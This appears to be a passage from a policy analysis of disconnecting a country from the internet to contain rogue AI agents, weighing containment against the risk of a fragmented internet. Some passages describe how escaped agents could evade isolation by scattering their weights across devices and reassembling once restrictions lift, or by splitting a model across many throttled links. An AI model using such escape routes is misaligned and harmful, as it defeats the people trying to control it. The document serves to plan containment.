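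5. **The lists diverge.** The new manager creates domains that ICANN does not recognise, or assigns one of ICANN's names to somebody else. Companies that sell abroad would object, because some of their customers would reach the wrong site.
6. **The rival outlasts the emergency.** Once the agents are gone and ICANN restores the domain, most members have no immediate use for the new root. It might survive because it has staff, a budget and governments that expect another disconnection.

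Adopting a list that differs from ICANN's would be much harder for a bystander than for the haven state. Suppose a country would lose *c* by leaving alone, and that this loss falls in proportion to *q*, the share of its foreign contacts who have also moved. If it values protection against deletion at *b*, it should leave when *b* is greater than *c*(1 − *q*). With *c* at 100 and *b* at 20, it would wait until more than 80% of its contacts had moved. If the disconnection raised *b* to 50, it would still wait for more than half, and few countries do that much of their foreign business with a haven state and countries friendly to it.

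The whole sequence looks unlikely. If the haven state were certain to restore its domain and each of the other five events had an even chance, several states would end up with a lasting rival root about 3% of the time. That estimate uses invented odds and treats the events as independent, which they are not. If the disconnection looked like one bloc attacking another, states friendly to the haven state would be more willing to adopt the list, agree on a manager and keep it going afterwards. If ICANN took no part in the disconnection, nothing would obviously set off the sequence, although a suspicious government could still start building a root in advance.

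A shared backup that copies ICANN's list seems more likely than a rival that people use every day. It would protect its members against deletion from that list without cutting them off from anyone, and it would not break anything by itself. But with the servers, the key and the manager already in place, its members could leave the common system much faster after a second disconnection. Outsiders could watch for two warning signs: governments making providers use the backup by default, and the same name leading to different places under the two lists.

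## Weighing the precedent against the containment

Supporters of disconnection think it would make an AI catastrophe less likely, and opponents think it would make a divided internet more likely. Both could be right, so a coalition would have to compare the two effects. One way is to put them both in dollars and disconnect the country only if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *F*

where

- *p* is the chance that the agents cause a catastrophe if the country stays connected
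- *r* is the share of that chance that isolation removes
- *L* is the loss from the catastrophe
- *C* is the direct cost of the disconnection, mostly to the people who lose their access
- *q* is the added chance of lasting internet fragmentation because of the disconnection
- *F* is the cost of that fragmentation

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not based on data. A catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the agents have a 5% chance of causing one, and isolating the haven state would cut that chance by a fifth. Isolation would therefore reduce the expected loss by 5% × 20% × $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The haven state has a $200 billion economy and would lose a fifth of its output for three months, or $10 billion. Lasting fragmentation would cost 1% of world output for ten years, or about $12 trillion.

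Subtracting the direct cost leaves $90 billion of benefit to weigh against the risk of fragmentation. That is 0.75% of the $12 trillion loss from lasting fragmentation, so the coalition should go ahead only if the disconnection raises the chance of that loss by less than 0.75 percentage points. This threshold changes a lot with the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Benefit of isolation | Break-even *q* |
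|---|---|---|
| No change | $100 billion | 0.75% |
| Isolation removes 10% of the risk | $50 billion | 0.33% |
| Isolation removes 60% of the risk | $300 billion | 2.4% |
| Isolation removes 1% of the risk | $5 billion | None, because the direct cost is larger |
| The catastrophe would cost $100 trillion | $1 trillion | 8.25% |
| The haven state's economy is $2 trillion | $100 billion | Zero |

Isolation removes most of the risk when few copies of the agents are running abroad and nearly all the links close, but very little once the agents have spread widely. If it removed less than 2% of the risk in this example, the coalition could reject it without considering the precedent. The coalition could also do so if the country had a $2 trillion economy, because the direct cost would cancel the whole benefit.

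The other cases are harder because there is no past case to measure, so nobody could show that *q* was 0.5% rather than 1%. The invented odds used earlier gave a 3% chance of a lasting rival root. If such a root did $12 trillion of damage, the expected cost would be $360 billion, far more than the benefit of isolation. But a rival root would be much less likely if carriers closed the links and ICANN took no part.

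If the coalition made a pessimistic guess of 5% for *q*, the total expected cost would be $610 billion. Isolation would then have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by 6.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is impossible when that chance is only 5% to begin with.

The rule also compares disconnection with doing nothing, but the coalition would usually have other options. Suppose blocking only the agents' addresses would remove 15% of the risk at almost no cost. Disconnecting the whole country would then remove only another 5%, worth $25 billion. Subtracting the direct cost leaves $15 billion and lowers the break-even *q* to 0.125%, so a good blocklist would make full disconnection much harder to justify.

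### What shutdowns have cost

The $10 billion direct cost looks high next to estimates for short shutdowns. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* estimated in 2016 that a day without the internet costs a highly connected country $23.6 million for every 10 million people, and a medium-connectivity one $6.6 million. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* gives the same results as shares of daily output, at least 1.9% and 1%. At those rates, three months offline would cost the example's haven state between $0.5 billion and $0.9 billion. Facebook funded Deloitte's study and had an interest in showing that shutdowns are expensive.

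Iran's 2026 blackout is a better comparison because it lasted 88 days. An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and the indirect losses at $70 million to $80 million, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*. If the two can be added, the blackout cost about $9 billion to $11 billion. The chamber's members wanted their connections back and may have had reason to overstate the losses, but the telecommunications minister's figure for the core of the digital economy, $35 million a day, was similar to the official's estimate of direct losses.

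Iran's economy is probably larger than the one in the example, so the loss was a smaller share of output. Its domestic network also limited the damage, although Ynet's *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* reports that the network was not enough for full economic activity. A country without one might lose a larger share. The cost of the blackout is also hard to separate from that of the simultaneous war.

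Statistical estimates don't settle the question. In *Net Loss* (2024), Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem used data on 92 countries to estimate that each additional day of a shutdown costs $86.58 per person. Over 88 days, this would come to about $7,600 per person, more than the average annual income of the countries with shutdowns in their data (about $7,500), so the estimate can't apply to a long disconnection. They also warn that the formulas behind widely quoted figures may overstate the cost, because it is unclear whether they allow for other causes of a fall in output. These formulas include the NetBlocks cost calculator, which a researcher used to put Iran's losses in January at $37.4 million a day, as reported in Fox News' *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis* (2026).

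For a small economy, the exact value of *C* has little effect on the break-even *q*, which would rise only from 0.75% to 0.83% if *C* were $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

The harm to neighbouring countries could matter more. CCDCOE's *Scenario 24*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes a country whose only internet provider depends on a network next door. When its neighbour closes its foreign links, hospitals, banks and police in the dependent country can barely work. A coalition that isolated a regional hub could do the same to several countries with no agents on their networks, and their losses all belong in *C*.

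The costs and benefits also fall on different people. If 20 million people live in the haven state, a direct cost of $10 billion comes to $500 per person. The $100 billion benefit, shared among the world's eight billion people, comes to about $12 per person. The coalition could afford to compensate the people it cut off, and having to pay them would give it more reason to keep the isolation short.

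### What a divided internet would cost

The closest published estimates are in the OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, a study of laws on where companies may send and store data. The OECD worked with the World Trade Organization and based the estimates on a business questionnaire and the WTO's model of global trade, according to *Data Flow Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025), a summary by ITIF, a Washington think tank. OECD economists estimate that world output would fall by more than 1% if these laws split along geopolitical blocs. If every country restricted its data flows, output would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%. Output falls much less in the bloc scenario partly because countries' rules already differ so much.

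The 1% in the example is therefore reasonable for a world divided into blocs. But countries can have restrictive data laws while the internet remains technically unified. A network whose parts could not exchange traffic at all might cost more than the OECD's worst case, while a rival root that copied ICANN's list would cost almost nothing. The ten-year duration is also an assumption.

So *F* depends heavily on which kind of fragmentation follows. The table below keeps the other numbers from the example and assumes that $200 million a year buys a government a network that can survive being cut off.

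| Outcome | Cost over ten years | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Ten governments build such networks | $20 billion | None, because isolation is worthwhile even if this is certain |
| Data rules split along blocs | $12 trillion | 0.75% |
| Every country restricts its data flows | $54 trillion | 0.17% |

Governments' behaviour so far suggests that the cheapest outcome is the most likely. Russia stayed in the common root zone, and European governments mostly just changed their software suppliers. A coalition might therefore estimate a 50% chance of the $20 billion outcome and a 0.3% chance of the $12 trillion one. The expected cost would be $10 billion from the first and $36 billion from the second, which is the outcome the coalition knows least about. The total is about half of the $90 billion available.

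Leaving the links open could also divide the internet, a risk that opponents of disconnection miss if they count only the damage from the precedent. If agents kept arriving from the haven state, other governments might close their own borders to foreign traffic and never fully reopen them. If the chance of this were 10% and isolating the state cut it by a fifth, the chance of fragmentation would fall by two percentage points. If the precedent raised it by one point, disconnection would on balance make fragmentation less likely.

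Dollar estimates also leave out much of the harm that opponents care about. The generous estimate given earlier was that a disconnection might lead to about ten extra shutdowns a year. If each lasted a day and affected 10 million people in a country with medium connectivity, they would cost about $66 million a year on Deloitte's figures, too little to affect the result. But governments often shut down the internet to stop people from organising or reporting abuses. Iran's January blackout accompanied a crackdown that killed tens of thousands of people, according to Western estimates cited by Ynet. If the precedent made one such crackdown easier, the harm would far exceed the lost output.

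### When the loss is too large to count

Some people think that rogue AI could kill everyone, so they would put *L* far above $10 trillion. With *L* at $10 quadrillion, isolation in the example would be worth $100 trillion, and the coalition should go ahead even if fragmentation were certain. Even a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe would make isolation worth $200 billion, twice the benefit in the original example. A government could then justify almost any disconnection by naming a large enough loss, and critics could not prove the figure wrong.

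The coalition could limit this by refusing to act below some minimum value of *p*, however large the possible loss. But there is also a mistake in the reasoning, because the same enormous loss belongs on both sides. If fragmentation raised the chance of a later AI catastrophe by *d*, the condition for disconnecting would be

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *q* × (*F* + *d* × *L*)

As *L* grows, *C* and *F* matter less, and the condition approaches *p* × *r* > *q* × *d*. In the example, *p* × *r* is 1%. If *q* were 5%, isolation would still be right unless fragmentation raised the chance of a later catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points. So for someone who cares mostly about extinction, the economic cost of a divided internet matters less than whether fragmentation would make the next outbreak harder to stop.

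### Whether a divided internet would be safer from AI

A divided internet could slow rogue agents down, in which case *d* would be negative. If each country had a national gateway with filters, agents would have fewer ways to copy themselves across borders, and a government that found agents abroad could close its links in minutes without waiting for a coalition.

But gateways do little about copies of the AI already inside the country, and new copies could use the links that most governments would keep open for trade.

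The loss of trust could do more damage. In the RAND exercise described by Smith and colleagues, participants acting as American officials found they needed to know who was behind the attack to shape the international response. Tracing rogue agents usually takes records from machines in several countries. Governments that suspect others of looking for an excuse to disconnect them may withhold those records, refuse foreign inspectors, and dismiss a report of agents on their networks as a pretext. Each refusal could give rogue agents another haven and make a joint response harder to arrange.

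On balance, *d* is probably positive. Slower spread might give defenders a few extra days or weeks, but a country that won't cooperate could shelter agents for years. Governments could get some of both benefits, though, by building ways to close their links quickly while continuing to share evidence and accept help, since filtering traffic doesn't have to end cooperation.

### Repeated use

A coalition that disconnects one country might do it again. Suppose each disconnection adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of lasting fragmentation and is worth $90 billion after direct costs. Each one would be worthwhile on its own, and ten would still be worthwhile together. After ten, the chance of fragmentation would be about 4.9%, for an expected cost of roughly $590 billion against a benefit of $900 billion.

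This depends on *q* and the benefit staying the same, which they probably wouldn't. The second disconnection would fail the test if it doubled *q* to 1%, or if the second emergency were half as serious, which would lower the break-even *q* to 0.33%. The more worrying possibility is that governments would go ahead anyway because the legal powers and lists of networks already existed.

There is some evidence that shutdowns become habitual. Tagat and colleagues found that a previous shutdown was the strongest predictor of another in the same country, raising its likelihood by 21.1 percentage points. The effect came mainly from countries where a few networks carry most of the traffic, which suggests that governments repeat shutdowns where they are easy to carry out. But a country with one political crisis is likely to have another, and the study can't fully separate a government's habits from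 its lasting problems. It also covered only shutdowns that governments imposed on their own people.

The coalition should count some of this cost when it makes its first decision. If acting once raised the chance of a later disconnection for a bad reason by 10 percentage points, and that later disconnection would do $200 billion of net harm, the expected cost of the first would rise by $20 billion. The break-even *q* would fall from 0.75% to 0.58%. But a first disconnection that ended quickly and by published rules might reassure other governments, so *q* could be lower the second time.

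### Safeguards and their side effects

A coalition can change these numbers through how it carries out the disconnection, but most of the available safeguards improve one and risk worsening another.

| Safeguard | Main improvement | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Lower *q*, because bystanders know when they are safe | A haven state could do just enough to avoid meeting them |
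| Collective authorization | Lower *q*, and more closed links | Lower *r* if the vote takes too long |
| Expiry date | Lower *C* and *q* | Lower *r* if agents can wait it out |
| Humanitarian links | Lower *C* | Lower *r*, because agents could use them |
| Agreed reconnection terms | Lower *C* and *q* | Disputes about whether the haven state has met them |
| Advance consent by treaty | Lower *q* among members | More frequent use |

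Criteria would need to specify what counts as evidence of agents, how long a government has to remove them, and what help it will receive before being cut off. They would also make it easier to refuse a request that did not meet them. The ITU's constitution already requires a state that suspends international communications to notify the other members, as CCDCOE explains. Egypt failed to do this when it shut down its internet in 2011.

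Collective authorization would help most if it included countries that often disagree with the coalition's leaders. But if the vote took long enough for *r* to fall from 20% to 10%, isolation would be worth $50 billion less, and the vote would have to lower *q* by more than 0.42 percentage points to compensate. A small group could instead approve the first few days of isolation, and a larger group could decide on any extension. Gruetzemacher similarly wants each more drastic step to require approval at a higher level.

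A fixed end date is risky because agents could plan around it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among many people's devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When reports suggest that the restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the AI, which he expects would run, though very slowly. He also thinks automatic barriers should leave systems disconnected when they break. An expiry date does the opposite, since the links reopen if nobody acts. The coalition could reduce the risk by reopening a few networks at a time and checking each before the next. This resembles his proposal that systems restart in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has verified them.

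Humanitarian links would carry traffic for hospitals, aid agencies and essential public services. Iran let favoured institutions and businesses connect during its blackout, so selective access is technically possible. Representatives of Iranian shopkeepers complained that a business gained little from a connection if its customers had none, but that problem matters less for a hospital ordering medicine.

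The coalition could make these links too slow to copy an AI quickly. A model with 500 gigabytes of weights would take about 46 days to cross a link limited to one megabit per second, which is enough for e-mail and medical records. But agents that controlled a hundred such links could split the file across them and finish in about eleven hours. Even one slow link could carry instructions to copies that had already escaped. So the coalition would have to allow very few of these links and inspect what they carried.

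These links would also weaken a legal objection. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cutting off another country's internet breaches its sovereignty to the extent that it interferes with essential government functions. Preserving medical services and police communications would reduce that interference. Most of the manual's experts thought a state owes human-rights duties abroad only where it physically controls territory or people, but a minority thought that power over someone's ability to exercise a right was enough. CCDCOE prefers the minority view, which would give the haven state's population a claim against the coalition.

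Reconnection terms have to specify exactly how restored access will be measured. When Iran began restoring access in May 2026, NetBlocks put traffic at about 80% of its earlier level and another monitoring company, Kentik, put it at about 39%, according to RFE/RL's *Back Online, Iranians Face The Same Internet Restrictions*. The two companies appear to have measured different things. A coalition could believe it had kept a promise to restore "full access" while the haven state accused it of breaking that promise.

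Trust in the connection can also take longer to recover than traffic. An Iranian journalist quoted by RFE/RL said that people saw the restored connection as temporary and that "trust has been lost." After the January blackout, the researcher quoted by Fox News found that demand for VPNs averaged 427% above normal, and thought Iranians were preparing for more shutdowns. Governments might react the same way if a coalition disconnected their countries, so a promise not to do it again without new evidence could matter as much as the technical terms.

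Advance consent would probably lower *q* the most. Treaty members could agree that if agents settled on one member's networks and it failed to remove them by a deadline, the others could close its links. In return, each member would get help with removal and a guarantee against disconnection by any other procedure. A member disconnected under these terms could hardly call it an attack on its sovereignty. But the governments most likely to shelter agents would be the least likely to sign, so the coalition would not have their consent.

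A treaty would also make disconnection a normal tool of international policy, with trained staff and regular exercises. Campaigners would object even if the criteria were strict. A UN expert on free expression wrote that "network shutdowns invariably fail to meet the standard of necessity." He was writing mainly about governments that silence their own people, but "invariably" allows no exception for containing AI.

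### Whether the exception would stay exceptional

The coalition would surely call its action unique, but that would not stop other governments from citing it as a precedent. Western governments called Kosovo's independence a special case, and Russia still cited it to justify annexing Crimea. A government that wanted to use the coalition's reasons would point to the similarities and ignore the differences.

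A precedent is harder to misuse if its conditions are demanding. Besides publishing its evidence, the coalition could win the support of rival powers, compensate the people it cut off, and reopen the links on terms set in advance. A government using AI as an excuse for a crackdown would probably do none of this, and other countries could point that out. Their criticism would be weaker if the coalition had skipped these steps too.

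RIPE NCC's freezes on sanctioned members' registrations suggest that a limited exception can last without growing much, but the registry had a narrow mandate and a strong reason to keep the exception small. A coalition of governments would decide the limits of its own power, often while its citizens were frightened.

So disconnections could probably remain rare, but not unique. Much would depend on how the coalition handled the next request. If a government asked it to isolate a rival on weak evidence, a refusal would give other countries some reason to believe in the criteria, but agreeing because the rival was unpopular would give them good reason to start building networks that nobody else could cut off.
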